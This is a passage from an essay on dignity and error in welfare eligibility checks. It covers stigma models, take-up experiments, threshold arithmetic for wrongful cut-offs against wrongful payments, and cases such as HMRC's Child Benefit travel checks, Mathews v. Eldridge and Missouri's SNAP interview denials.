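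In *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?*, Firth (2013) replies that people feel shame only when they believe they lack something that gives a person value. In a society that believed in equality, nobody would think a person's worth depended on marketable talent, so admitting to a lack of it would not be shameful. Firth defends this only for an ideal society, which the cook's is not. Still, if shame depends on beliefs, an agency can reinforce or weaken it through what it asks and how it asks. The agency needs to know whether the children's father lives in the household or pays support, but not why he left. Software can help by fetching a wage record, so the cook doesn't have to explain to a stranger why her hours were cut.

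In February 2010, Germany's constitutional court recognized a right to a subsistence minimum, deriving it from the constitution's guarantee of human dignity together with the principle of the social state, as Egidy explains in *The Fundamental Right to the Guarantee of a Subsistence Minimum*. The court objected that parliament had not calculated the benefits of the time by a transparent method based on real needs, though it did not find them plainly too low.

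The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 5 November 2019* (2019) applied this right to benefit cuts. A job center had cut a trained warehouse clerk's basic benefit by 30% after he told an employer that he would rather work in sales than in the warehouse job on offer. It raised the cut to 60% after he failed to use a voucher for a trial in a sales job. The basic rate for a single adult was then €391 a month, so the second cut would have left €156.40.

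The court held that the state may limit benefits to people in real need, require them to look for work, and enforce this with a 30% cut. Officials must be able to waive the cut in extreme hardship and end it once the person cooperates. The court rejected cuts of 60% and 100% because there was too little evidence about their effects to justify such a burden. It also held that the minimum covers some social and cultural life as well as food, and that people cannot lose their dignity through bad behavior.

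The ruling concerned penalties for refusing work, so applying it to eligibility checks is an inference. If its reasoning also applies there, an agency could injure dignity by recovering a genuine debt so fast that the person cannot buy food, or by keeping payments suspended after the person has sent everything it asked for. Even someone who had committed fraud would keep a claim to the minimum. SNAP, by contrast, permanently excludes people after a third violation.

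The accounts conflict in places. Pinzani and Piroli, in *Making social shame visible*, count unemployment rules as "institutional humiliation" when they end up testing whether people are willing to find a job, while the German court allows such tests if they are proportionate. Most agencies could not run an unemployment program under Pinzani and Piroli's view, but they could give reasons, ask only necessary questions and avoid presuming guilt. Those steps would improve a check under any of these accounts.

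### Alston's report on the digital welfare state

Philip Alston wrote *Extreme poverty and human rights* (2019) for the United Nations General Assembly when he was the UN special rapporteur on that subject. He argues that digital systems often treat people who have a right to help as applicants who must convince the state that they deserve it.

Alston lists seven risks to dignity:

- Online questions decide eligibility, which puts vulnerable people at a further disadvantage.
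- The agency announces decisions in a way that leaves no room for questions.
- Rigid rules ignore good excuses, such as missing an appointment to care for a relative.
- The system responds slowly when a payment suddenly stops or a card fails.
- Other people can see that someone is on benefits, or claimants have to wait in long lines.
- Designers build for the majority, which may not suit people in unusual difficulty.
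- Claimants lose human contact and compassion that some of them need.

A benefits system can injure dignity even when its decisions are correct. For example, a payment card that is recognizable as a welfare card can give the right amount to the right person and still embarrass them at every checkout. Alston received accounts of such problems from Australia, New Zealand and South Africa.

Alston also warns that agencies can store information indefinitely and search it for inconsistencies to hold against claimants. According to one submission to the report, fraud often results from confusion, complexity and the inability to correct the resulting errors. A system that keeps records long enough could eventually find, for almost anyone, a work shift that the person forgot to report.

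The report draws on visits to the United States and Britain and about 60 submissions from governments, advocacy groups, academics and others. People who write to a UN investigator usually want to complain or defend a program, so the submissions can show that these problems occur but not how common they are. Alston thinks the technology could greatly improve poor people's lives. His recommendations include involving claimants in designing systems and always offering a genuine non-digital alternative.

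### Stigma as a price of claiming

If claiming is degrading, some eligible people may prefer to go without. Economists have tried to measure this by treating stigma, the shame or lowered standing that goes with claiming, as a price. Robert Moffitt's *An Economic Model of Welfare Stigma* (1983) set out to explain why people turn down money they could have. In simplified form, a person claims if

u(Y + γB) − φ > u(Y)

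Y is the person's other income, B is the benefit, and u converts money into well-being. The fixed term φ is the discomfort of being a claimant at all. The factor γ is the value of a benefit dollar compared with an earned one, so a γ below 1 means that every extra benefit dollar brings some shame. Moffitt's full model also lets people choose how many hours to work, because earnings reduce the benefit. Using data on American women who headed families and could claim cash assistance, Moffitt found a fixed discomfort from claiming but no sign that the shame grew with the amount.

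A fixed loss of well-being from claiming deters people who would gain little from the benefit. Well-being here is the logarithm of monthly income, as in the earlier example of the cook's lost benefits. The table sets γ to 1 and φ to an invented value of 0.1.

| Monthly income | Benefit | Gain in well-being before stigma | Does the person claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $300 | 0.26 | Yes |
| $1,000 | $50 | 0.05 | No |
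| $5,000 | $300 | 0.06 | No |

Stigma works here as defenders of burdens hope, but people differ in how much shame they feel. A neighbor with the same $1,000 income as the cook but a φ of 0.3 would refuse the $300, despite needing it just as much.

The first row also shows why take-up, the share of eligible people who claim, is a poor measure of injured dignity. The person in that row claims because the money matters more than the shame, but the shame still cancels more than a third of the good the benefit does. A humiliating system might have high take-up among the poorest people because they need the money most.

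Moffitt's method infers the disutility of claiming from the fact that people don't claim, so the estimate of φ may include paperwork, ignorance of the program and other administrative burdens as well as stigma. To isolate stigma, researchers need to change it while holding everything else the same.

### Experiments with the wording

Saurabh Bhargava and Dayanand Manoli worked with the US tax agency to test, among other things, whether reducing stigma would increase claims (*Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, 2015). They sent mailings to 35,050 people who had failed to claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-paid workers, despite an earlier notice. These people had left a total of $26 million unclaimed. The researchers randomly varied the mailings, and in some they tried to reduce stigma by stressing that recipients had earned the money through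 work, or that most eligible people claim it. These messages did not increase claims. A simpler notice raised the share of recipients who claimed from about 14% to about 23%, and telling people how much money they might get also increased claims.

Lasky-Fink and Linos (2024), in *Improving Delivery of the Social Safety Net*, tested ways to encourage people to apply for emergency rental assistance, which American cities offered during the pandemic. In two field experiments with 117,073 people, some received information about the program, and others received similar information in language meant to make asking for help less shameful. Information alone raised requests for an application by 52% compared with sending nothing. The destigmatizing language raised requests by about another 18% and engagement with the message by 36%. In follow-up online experiments with 1,258 people, the wording reduced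 the shame people felt about themselves but did not change their opinion of the program.

The effect was smaller for completed applications than for initial interest. According to Harvard Kennedy School, an earlier draft put the increase in completed applications at about 11%, and the 2024 policy brief calls the increase in applications "directional", meaning that it was positive but could have been chance. A destigmatizing message costs almost nothing to send, so even a small real effect would be worthwhile, but much of the 36% was people who showed interest and went no further.

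The two studies may disagree because they concern different kinds of help. Workers get the tax credit through a tax return, much as other people get a refund, so a letter may have little stigma to remove. Asking the city to pay one's rent is harder to see that way. The people in the tax study had also already ignored one notice, and those most sensitive to wording may have responded to that notice and so been left out of the study. Nobody has varied the program, the audience and the message within one experiment, so these explanations remain guesses. In *Stigma and the Social Safety Net*, Lasky-Fink, Linos and Wallace (2026) still call it an open question whether stigma is "a meaningful—or movable—barrier" to claiming.

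Both studies tested invitations, and a friendly invitation does not change what happens at the interview or in a later fraud check, so neither can show what a wrongful accusation does to people. The evidence on that is mainly testimony, such as the objections to the first Robodebt settlement. Alston cites research with civil society groups in which worries about stigma and being targeted were more prominent than worries about privacy.

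An agency that uses risk scores could measure how investigations affect later claims. Among claimants whose claims were correct, it could compare those who scored just above the cut-off, and so were investigated, with those who scored just below it and were not. The two groups should otherwise be nearly identical. If fewer of the investigated claimants applied again when they next needed help, the investigation probably deterred them.

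### Is dignity more than a list of harms?

An economist could accept all this evidence and still see no need for the concept of dignity. Shame, fear and lost time are harms, and if an agency counted them properly, dignity might add nothing. Firth describes a similar argument, that a theory aiming at equal welfare already gives a reason not to ask shaming questions, because shame lowers welfare. A vague concept of dignity can also hurt the people it is meant to help. In 2008 Canada's Supreme Court stopped using dignity as its test for discrimination, after finding that it could be "confusing and difficult to apply" and had become an extra burden on people claiming equal treatment.

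The two views lead to different conclusions when nobody notices the wrong. Suppose a parent in the Netherlands was given a higher risk score because of her nationality, but she passed the check, received the right amount on time and never learned about the score. She lost nothing and felt nothing. If the government still wronged her, then dignity covers something that a list of harms leaves out. I think most people would say it did, and Margalit's test supports that answer, since a person can have a sound reason to feel humiliated without feeling it.

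Such pure cases are rare, and someone who counts only harms would usually condemn the same systems, because unfair scores tend to hurt somebody eventually. In practice, governments seldom count the harms. Alston points out that when they do compare costs and benefits, they look at financial balance sheets and leave out dignity, autonomy and privacy. A government could weigh harm to these against savings, or treat dignity as a limit on what savings can justify, as the German court does with the subsistence minimum.

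### Would people rather face a machine?

Wolff's complaint about rudeness concerns human officials, who can be cruel, nosy or bored. A claimant might find it easier to type an embarrassing fact into a form than to say it across a desk. *It's Only a Computer* (2014), by Gale Lucas and colleagues, gives some experimental support for this. Volunteers answered personal questions from an animated interviewer on a screen. Some believed a computer controlled it, and others believed a person did. The first group reported less fear of disclosing things about themselves, and observers rated them as more willing to open up.

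The volunteers' rent did not depend on their answers, and the computer was not judging whether they were telling the truth. Claimants may feel differently about a machine that can refuse them. Florida's system, for example, frightened Rose when she appealed. Alston argues that some people in serious difficulty need human compassion, though his report does not measure how many do or whether officials usually provide it.

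Talking to a person can also help claimants explain their circumstances. The German court heard evidence that people in need often failed to do so when they could respond only in writing. It therefore required job centers to offer a hearing when there were signs of problems such as illness or family trouble, and noted that such hearings were rare in practice. The finding concerned written statements, and a good conversational system might draw out more than a form does. But a claimant also needs someone with the authority to accept the explanation, and a system that only collects answers lacks that authority.

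People's preferences probably depend on the task. The cook might happily upload her payslips without speaking to anyone, but want to talk to a person when the letter about fraud arrives. An agency that offers both options doesn't have to guess which one people prefer, provided that choosing a person doesn't mean waiting weeks longer.

### Do checks protect claimants' good name?

Supporters of strict screening can also appeal to dignity. If voters think anyone can cheat, they may suspect everyone on benefits, and the cook's neighbors will wonder about her groceries. Reliable checks would let her claim without apology. The German court made a related financial argument that a social state depends on public funds going only to people in true need.

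This is a good reason to have checks, but it holds only if the public hears that most claimants pass them. Governments tend to publicize the cheats they catch. When Australia launched Robodebt alongside a fraud taskforce, for example, the government led the public to expect far more fraud than there was. Such publicity lowers the standing of honest claimants even if every case it mentions is real fraud.

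How the agency chooses whom to check also matters. Comparing every claimant's income with wage records singles nobody out, but picking people by a score implies something about them. Selective checks are cheaper and may catch more per check, so an agency may still have good reason to use them. It could limit the insult by choosing some cases at random and saying so in the letter. The cook and her neighbors would then have no reason to think she did anything wrong.

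## How should wrongful denials be weighed against wrongful payments?

When software flags the restaurant cook's claim, the agency doesn't know whether cutting her off would save public money or take groceries from an honest family. It can estimate how often its flags are right and decide how bad a wrongful cut-off is compared with a wrongful payment.

### How sure should the agency be?

Let p be the probability that a flagged claim is wrong, B the good that acting does if it is, and L the harm that acting does if it isn't. Over many such claims, acting brings an average gain of pB and an average loss of (1 − p)L. It does more good than harm only if

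pB > (1 − p)L, or equivalently p > L/(L + B)

Suppose that cutting off an honest household does five times as much harm as stopping a wrongful payment does good. Then cut-offs do more good than harm only if p, the probability that a cut-off is correct, exceeds 5/6, or about 83%. That means more than five correct cut-offs for every wrongful one.

B and L depend on how the agency responds to a flag, so the same flag can justify one response but not another. The ratios in this table are invented, but their order is realistic.

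| Response to the flag | Harm if the claim is correct (L), as a multiple of B | Share of flags that must be right |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a payslip | 0.1 | 9% |
| Hold one payment while checking | 1 | 50% |
| Cut off the benefit | 5 | 83% |
| Accuse the person of fraud | 50 | 98% |

### Why a good screen can be wrong most of the time

In a program with 100,000 claims, 2% of them wrong, a screen that catches 90% of the wrong claims and flags 5% of the correct ones would flag 1,800 wrong claims and 4,900 correct ones.

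| | Wrong claims | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 |
| Flagged | 1,800 | 4,900 |
| Not flagged | 200 | 93,100 |

Only 1,800 of the 6,700 flags are correct, or 27%. If B is $300 and L is $1,500, cutting off everyone the screen flags saves $540,000 and causes $7.35 million in harm.

Asking flagged claimants a question first is likely to work much better. Suppose each letter costs the agency $20 in staff time and an honest claimant $30 worth of effort, and the letters uncover every wrong claim that the screen flagged. The 6,700 letters would then cost $281,000 in total, leaving a net gain of $259,000.

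That result depends on what happens to people who don't answer. If the agency cuts them off, it does $1,500 of harm to each honest person who missed the letter, and about 170 such people, or 3.5% of the 4,900, are enough to cancel the gain. In Australia's Robodebt trials, most people did not respond to the letter, so a letter that leads automatically to a cut-off is closer to a cut-off than to a question.

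For 83% of its flags to be right, the agency could have only 360 false flags alongside its 1,800 true ones, a false positive rate of about 0.4%. It could raise the score at which it flags a claim, but it would then miss more of the wrong claims. Or it could have someone check each flag before acting, but that person would have to clear about 93% of the false flags without clearing any of the true ones.

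### Britain's Child Benefit checks

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), recently faced this problem with Child Benefit, which goes to about 6.9 million families. The National Audit Office, the public spending watchdog, reports in *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) that HMRC loses an estimated 2.0% of Child Benefit spending, or £270 million a year, to fraud and error. Most of the loss happens because people don't report changes, such as a move abroad.

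HMRC had no reliable way to find people who had left the country, so it matched its claims against airline data held by the Home Office, the interior ministry. The match picked out claimants who seemed to have been away for more than 12 weeks. HMRC knew the data could mislead, because airlines record an intention to travel even if the passenger cancels. In a 2024 pilot, experienced staff first checked payroll records for signs that claimants still worked in Britain, and dropped 12% of the matches. Of the people HMRC then investigated, 61% turned out to be ineligible.

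When HMRC expanded the checks in August 2025, it could not get the experienced staff it had planned on. It decided the payroll check was too complicated for temporary workers and moved it to the end of the process. It also searched five years of travel records instead of one. HMRC opened 23,794 enquiries and suspended each person's payments when it sent the letter. For trips to most European countries, people received 14 pages with more than 70 standard questions.

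By late July 2026 HMRC had closed about 23,700 of these cases. Its chief executive told Parliament that about 14,400 of the claimants were eligible and 9,300, or 39%, were not (Marks, 2026). Rearranging the threshold formula gives the largest ratio of L to B at which suspending payments would still have been worthwhile.

| Group | Share found ineligible | Suspension does more good than harm if L is below |
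|---|---|---|
| Pilot, after the payroll check | 61% | 1.6 times B |
| First rollout | 39% | 0.65 times B |
| Northern Ireland claimants in the first rollout | 10% | 0.11 times B |
| Revised process, since March 2026 | Almost half | Just under B |

HMRC could reply that stopping an ineligible claim saves a very large amount. It estimated that the first rollout saved £60 million, or about £6,450 for each ineligible claimant, while the average family receives only about £160 a month. By that comparison, even wrongly suspending a family's payments for a few months looks acceptable.

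But HMRC could have had nearly all of those savings by asking first and suspending later. Waiting a month would have meant paying the 9,300 ineligible claimants about £1.5 million more. Divided among the 14,400 eligible families, that is about £104 each. So suspending without warning was worthwhile only if losing an expected payment and working to get it back harmed the average family by less than £104. HMRC's estimated return of 14 to 1 on the whole exercise doesn't justify every step in it. Claimants now get a month to prove that they live in Britain before their payments stop.

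An average can also hide a group for whom the flag is nearly worthless. People who flew out of Northern Ireland and came home through the Republic crossed a land border, so the data showed them leaving and never returning. HMRC investigated 826 Northern Ireland claimants, and 744 of them were eligible. It now excludes people who travel to the Republic.

Even the 39% is uncertain. The share of closed cases counted as ineligible rose from 8% at the end of December to 41% by the end of February, when HMRC had closed thousands more. Marks does not explain the increase. The harder cases may have taken longer to close, but if HMRC also counted people who never replied as ineligible, some of the 9,300 may have been eligible.

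Dunton (2026), in *HMRC ‘must learn lessons’ from botched crackdown on Child Benefit fraud*, reports that the head of the National Audit Office praised HMRC for trying the data but said it had not struck the right balance. The watchdog recommended that HMRC tell its staff how much risk it is willing to accept. A written ratio of L to B would do that, and outsiders could then challenge it.

### *Mathews v. Eldridge*

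American judges weigh the same things when they decide how much procedure the Constitution requires. George Eldridge received Social Security disability benefits until officials concluded, from a questionnaire and medical reports, that he had recovered. He argued that he was entitled to a hearing before the payments stopped. The Supreme Court had required such a hearing for welfare recipients six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) it set out three factors for deciding such cases:

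- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the existing procedure takes that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional safeguards
- the government's interest, including the money and work that the safeguards would demand

The Court did not turn these factors into a formula, but one is easy to see in them. If a safeguard lowers the chance of a wrongful cut-off by q and costs C, it is worth having when qL > C, where L is the loss from a wrongful cut-off. Of the 6,700 flags in the example, 73% are false. A phone call that cleared nine in ten of the false ones would lower the risk by 66 percentage points. With L at $1,500, that is worth about $990 per flag, far more than a phone call costs.

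The Court ruled against Eldridge. It reasoned that disability benefits, unlike welfare, don't depend on need, so a person who loses them is less likely to be destitute. It also thought doctors' reports settle most disability cases better than oral testimony would. Claimants could still have a full hearing afterward and collect back pay if they won, although the Court acknowledged that this process took more than a year. It added that the cost of protecting people who probably don't qualify may come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

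Justice Brennan's dissent noted that, in the meantime, lenders had foreclosed on the Eldridge family's home and repossessed their furniture, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children were sleeping in one bed. The majority deliberately set the rule for "the generality of cases", and a rule based on the typical loss will be wrong for the families who lose most.

The Court also had trouble with the second factor. The parties put the share of decisions reversed anywhere from 3.3% to 58.6%, depending on the denominator. The Court found neither figure decisive, partly because claimants could add new evidence on appeal. Instead, it gave substantial weight to officials' good-faith belief that their procedures were fair. Michigan's experience suggests caution about relying on such beliefs, since the director of its unemployment agency defended automated fraud findings to the federal government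 even after she had turned them off.

Soon after the ruling, the legal scholar Mashaw criticized the Court in *The Supreme Court's Due Process Calculus for Administrative Adjudication* for emphasizing questions of technique over questions of value. Dignity is one value such a calculation can miss. Waldron would give people a hearing because they are owed one, whereas under the three factors a hearing counts for little if it rarely changes the result.

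A later law review article, *Adaptable Due Process*, accepts the method and argues that the facts have changed. Welfare agencies now cut people off through automated decisions that are hard to challenge. More recipients have jobs and would have to miss work to attend a hearing, and fewer can get a lawyer. The article suggests that courts may need to weigh the factors again even for welfare recipients, who already have the right that Eldridge was denied.

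### Should losses to the poor count for more?

Differences in income alone can produce a ratio close to five to one. On the logarithmic measure of well-being used earlier, losing $300 hurts a household on $1,000 a month about six times as much as it hurts one on $5,000. If the savings from a cut-off go to taxpayers with the higher income, L is about 6B before counting any late fees or illness, and the threshold is 86%.

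Defenders of strict screening often assume that the savings go to other people in need. In *Food Stamp Program Integrity Measures Will Lower Costs for States*, a report from the advocacy group Foundation for Government Accountability, Terryberry (2025) argues that removing ineligible people from SNAP preserves money for "the truly needy". If the $300 did go to another household on $1,000 a month, that household would gain 0.26 on the same scale, compared with the 0.36 the first one lost, and the threshold would fall to 58%.

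It matters a great deal whether an agency spends the savings from stricter checks on other claimants. A government that says stricter checks help the needy could commit the savings to them in advance. Michigan's legislature instead used some of the unemployment agency's penalty fund to help balance the state budget.

People also disagree about how bad each mistake is. *Second-Best Fairness* (Cappelen, Cappelen and Tungodden, 2023) reports experiments in the United States and Norway in which participants decided whether to pay a worker who had claimed compensation. Only workers who had not been offered work were entitled to it, and participants could not be sure who was telling the truth. Most minded refusing a deserving worker more than paying an undeserving one. But *FAIR paper published in American Economic Review* (Folkestad, 2023) reports that most of the 26,500 participants felt strongly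 about avoiding one of the two mistakes, and that views differed by country and politics. A compromise weighting might therefore suit few people, and one election could change it a lot.

It also matters whose opinion an agency seeks. Dong, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2025), in *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, asked Americans and Britons to choose between a public servant and an AI program that was faster but wrongly rejected more claims. For each week saved, Americans would accept an average increase in false rejections of 2.4 percentage points, and Britons 5 points. Claimants were more reluctant than other people to let the AI decide. Non-claimants overestimated claimants' willingness, even when the researchers paid them to guess correctly, while British claimants guessed non-claimants' views fairly accurately.

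A further experiment, with 800 Americans, suggests why. Claimants and non-claimants gave similar weight to false rejections, but claimants gave speed about half as much weight. Officials who have never claimed benefits may therefore overestimate how much claimants value a quick answer. This doesn't prove that claimants would choose a higher L than everyone else, and an agency that wants to know would have to ask them.

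### Can many small savings outweigh one ruined household?

Suppose a new screen saves each of a million taxpayers $2 a year and leads to the wrongful eviction of one family. A formula that compares the total savings with the family's loss would very likely justify the screen.

Some philosophers think this kind of addition is a mistake. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician trapped under equipment at a television station, receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him at once would interrupt a World Cup match watched by millions. Scanlon thinks the station should rescue him however large the audience, because no single viewer has a complaint that compares with his. By the same reasoning, no taxpayer who loses $2 has a complaint that compares with the evicted family's.

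The opposing argument is that governments constantly make such trades and could hardly function otherwise. They build roads, for example, knowing that some people will die on them. Nobody knows in advance which family the screen will hurt, so each eligible household faces only a small risk, and it might accept that risk in return for a program that voters are willing to fund. This argument is good when the same people share the risk and the benefit, as drivers do with roads, but it is weaker for public benefits because most of the taxpayers who save $2 will never be flagged.

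An agency can avoid much of the dilemma by limiting what any one household can lose. If it keeps paying part of the benefit while it checks a case, caps how fast it recovers debts, and can make an emergency payment within a day, a family has an unpleasant month after a mistake instead of losing its home. The agency is then using the formula to compare small losses with small savings, which even Scanlon's followers could accept more easily.

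### Are some accusations wrong at any price?

The formula would allow an agency to accuse people of fraud without any evidence about them individually, as long as enough members of their group were guilty. If 99% of the people with a certain wage pattern had lied, the group would exceed the table's 98% threshold, and the agency could accuse them all without questioning any of them. The only reason it could give the innocent 1% would be that others with similar records were guilty.

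*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (Ahn, 2026) proposes that agencies first exclude any use of AI that breaches minimum rights, and only then compare the remaining options on cost and performance. The paper is conceptual and has no empirical tests, but Germany's constitutional court reasoned similarly when it refused to let the state cut subsistence benefits by 60% or more without good evidence about the effects.

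The difficulty is deciding what to forbid. A workable rule would ban certain ways of accusing people, such as finding fraud from a statistical pattern alone, from an averaged wage, or from an unanswered letter, and still let an agency pursue anyone against whom it has evidence. Michigan's ban on fraud findings based solely on computer-identified discrepancies is a rule of this kind. A ban on ever accusing an innocent person would end all fraud enforcement, because every court and every investigator sometimes gets it wrong. Under the narrower rule, some people who committed fraud will escape, and a government that adopts it should say so.

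### The case for strict screening

The strongest evidence for strict screening comes from the pandemic, when American states had to pay benefits to millions of newly jobless people almost at once. *Unemployment Insurance* (2023), a report from the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), estimates that fraud in unemployment programs came to between $100 billion and $135 billion from April 2020 to May 2023, or 11% to 15% of everything the programs paid. The Department of Labor thought the estimate was too high, and GAO defended its method.

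By March 2023 states had reported recovering only $1.2 billion in fraudulent payments, about 1% of GAO's lower estimate of the total. When an agency can recover so little, preventing a wrongful payment is worth almost its full amount, so B is high.

A higher base rate also makes each flag more likely to be right. Suppose 13% of claims were fraudulent, taking GAO's share of dollars as a rough guide to the share of claims. The screen in the earlier example, whose flags were right 27% of the time, would then flag 11,700 fraudulent claims and 4,350 honest ones, so 73% of its flags would be right. That is still below the five-to-one cut-off, but it easily justifies holding a first payment until the person proves who they are. Relaxing checks in an emergency, when fraud is most common, is therefore a mistake unless the checks would delay honest people so long that L rises even faster than B.

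Michigan's unemployment agency has both fined innocent people and penalized fraud too lightly. *Unemployment agency undercalculated penalties for fraud*, from Michigan Capitol Confidential, a news outlet run by a free-market think tank, describes a December 2023 state audit. The auditors found that the agency had set fraud penalties too low about half the time and may have missed $840 million in penalties. Investigators made no attempt to recover the money in 96.7% of the cases sampled. The auditors partly blamed the programming of MiDAS, the same software that had issued the wrongful fines.

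The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues* (2023) objects that one of the audit's findings rested on only five cases, and reports that the agency had recovered more than $90 million from fraudsters. The $840 million also consists of penalties the agency could have charged, most of which it would probably never have collected. Even so, it is hard to defend an agency that had evidence of theft and did not ask for the money back.

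Weak eligibility checks can hurt honest claimants too. Michigan later decided that it had overpaid many people during the pandemic. By the end of 2023 it had waived more than 76,000 of these debts, worth over $555 million, or about $7,300 each. It had also stopped collecting on pandemic claims while it dealt with protests and appeals, and had refunded more than $13 million to workers. It may be kinder to refuse ineligible people promptly, so that they can look for other help, than to pay them and demand the money back a year later, after they have spent it.

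Deterrence is another reason to check. Suppose a person who cheats gains g and pays P if caught. The agency catches a share q of the cheats and wrongly punishes a share r of honest claimants. Cheating leaves a person worse off than honesty would if

(q − r)P > g

Michigan's old penalty made a cheat repay the money plus four times that amount, so P was 5g, and q had to exceed r by only 20 percentage points. With a 15% penalty, the gap would have to be 87 points. The best defense of a harsh penalty is that it lets an agency deter fraud while checking few people. Deterrence also raises B. If each cheat the agency stops discourages two others, B triples, and the five-to-one threshold falls from 83% to 63%.

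False accusations undermine deterrence because r reduces the left side of the same inequality. A worker who expects to be accused either way has less reason to report honestly. A penalty also doesn't deter someone who forgot to report a shift or misunderstood the form, and far more of the money that states tried to recover in SNAP in 2016 was due to recipients' mistakes than to fraud.

Supporters of strict checks also argue that the checks keep the public willing to pay for benefits. Cappelen and colleagues found that a substantial minority strongly object to paying the undeserving, and a program needs some of their votes. But most people in those experiments objected more to wrongful refusals than to wrongful payments, and the National Audit Office found that wrongly suspending Child Benefit had damaged public trust. A government that wants to keep public support therefore has to limit both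 kinds of error.

Terryberry's recommendations for SNAP show how the threshold can separate good strictness from bad. She wants states to compare their rolls with wage, death, prison and lottery records, and to make some adults recertify more often. Comparing records requires nothing of most claimants, so it places little burden on honest people as long as the agency asks claimants about any mismatch. More frequent recertification makes every honest household it covers repeat the process, and some will lose benefits because they miss an interview. Terryberry calls for removing "all ineligible enrollees" but does not account for the eligible people who would also lose benefits.

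### Do hurdles send aid to the people who need it?

The economists Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued for using hurdles to screen claimants in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). Suppose a program divides $30,000 equally among 100 claimants, who get $300 each. If it makes them queue for a few hours, which takes time worth $20 to each of them, the 25 who need the money least may stay away. The other 75 then get $400 each and are $80 better off after subtracting the value of their time.

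The best experimental support for application hurdles comes from Indonesia. In *Self-Targeting* (2016), Vivi Alatas and colleagues compared villages where the government enrolled poor households automatically with villages where households had to apply. Recipients were substantially poorer in the villages that required applications, because better-off households mostly expected to fail the test and didn't apply. Making it somewhat harder to apply did not improve targeting further, so even this evidence supports only a small hurdle.

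An American experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Take-Up and Targeting* (2019), Amy Finkelstein and Matthew Notowidigdo studied 30,000 older people who were probably eligible for SNAP but had not enrolled. Over nine months, 6% of those left alone enrolled, compared with 11% of those given information and 18% of those also given help with applying. The people who enrolled because of the information or help had higher incomes and were less sick than those who enrolled without it. The ordinary hurdles had therefore kept out people who had less need but whom the program was still meant to serve.

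Other evidence goes against hurdles. Manasi Deshpande and Yue Li found in *Who Is Screened Out?* (2019) that when the Social Security Administration closed local offices that helped people apply for disability benefits, the number of recipients in the surrounding areas fell by 16%. The closures especially hurt people with little education. In Indiana, Wu and Meyer found that automation discouraged less needy people from applying but drove out needier recipients at recertification.

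These results are consistent if the effect depends on the kind of hurdle. People who badly need the money will usually wait in a queue. Complicated forms and phone interviews require people to read well, keep records and answer the phone during a shift, all of which illness and poverty make harder. The Indonesian households also had a fair idea of whether they would pass, while applicants for disability benefits often don't, so the agency can infer little about need from who is discouraged.

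The Indiana results suggest that timing also matters. To get the advantages of a hurdle, a program could ask applicants for a modest effort at the start, then renew claims from records it already holds and contact households only when those records change.

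## What does a person need to contest an automated decision?

An agency will make some wrongful decisions however it weighs the two errors, and the people affected need a way to get them corrected. Suppose the restaurant cook loses her SNAP benefits because software misread her wage record. To get them back, she needs everything in the left column of this table, and a failure in any one row can prevent that.

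| What the cook needs | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Notice that reaches her | The agency writes to an old address, as Michigan's did |
| Reasons she can answer | The letter gives "income" as the reason, with no amount or month |
| The evidence and the rule | She has to disprove a figure without seeing where it came from, as in Robodebt |
| A deadline she can meet | Her time runs out while she is on hold |
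| Payment during the appeal | She wins after four months, but has lost her apartment |
| A reviewer who can change the result | Staff can read the screen to her but not override it |
| Correction for everyone with the same problem | The agency repairs her file and leaves the software alone |

### *Goldberg v. Kelly*

The main American authority is *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970). New York City let welfare recipients object in writing before it stopped their payments, but gave them a hearing only afterward. The Supreme Court ruled that the hearing had to come first, because someone wrongly cut off from welfare may have nothing to live on while they wait. The city had to give timely notice with detailed reasons, let recipients argue their case in person and question adverse witnesses, and allow them to bring a lawyer. An impartial official then had to decide based on the rules and the evidence at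 the hearing, and explain the decision.

Justice Black predicted in dissent that if the government could not easily stop paying people, it would investigate applicants for longer before starting payments, so eligible people would wait. The risk is real, and it's one reason to monitor how long applications take as well as how agencies handle cut-offs.

Under federal SNAP rules, a state must usually warn a household at least ten days before cutting its benefits. If the household requests a hearing within that time, it can keep its old benefits until the decision, which is due within 60 days. If it loses, it must repay the extra benefits, so a household contesting a cut of $300 a month could owe about $600.

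This protection does not help applicants, who have no earlier payment to continue. It also ends with the household's certification period, so someone who loses SNAP at recertification goes without benefits during an appeal. In Indiana, automation drove out the neediest people at recertification.

### Refused for not getting through

In January 2022 Mary Holmes tried to apply for SNAP in Missouri. According to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit's opinion in *Holmes v. Bax* (2026), she called three times for a form, then paid a relative to drive her to an office. She handed in her application there and asked to have the required interview that day, but staff refused. Over the next month she called at least eleven times, repeatedly holding for more than two hours, and never reached anyone who could interview her. The state then denied her application because she had not been interviewed.

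The state's software denied any application that had no interview after 30 days, however often the person had tried to get one. *Holmes v. Knodell*, a May 2024 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri, explains why so many people failed to get an interview. In July 2023 the interview line turned away 64,053 calls, and callers who got into the queue waited over fifty minutes on average. Callers could book an appointment by phone only once they were in the queue, so people who were turned away never heard that option. The state also called most applicants once, but anyone who answered and pressed 2 to say they had no time to talk never got another call, so the cook could lose her chance by answering during a shift.

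More than half of the state's refusals that month were for missed interviews. In *Holmes v. Bax* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Missouri gave the figure for March 2025 as 48% of applications. The court may have meant 48% of refusals, which would be far fewer people, since it had used both denominators for its similar 2023 figure.

No single rule caused this, so there was no faulty line of code to remove. In *Due Process on Hold*, Daw, Pache and Zhou (2026) studied it with a queueing model of how callers arrive, wait, give up and return, fitted to records from four of the state's call centers. People who need food call back after hanging up, which adds to later queues, but the standard staffing formula assumes they don't. To keep the average wait under a minute at one center with 52 staff, the standard formula called for 125 people, while the model with redialing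 called for 194. At another center, both gave 58.

When the lines are overloaded, the model implies a simple formula for the number of people who give up for good each day:

people lost = N − S × r

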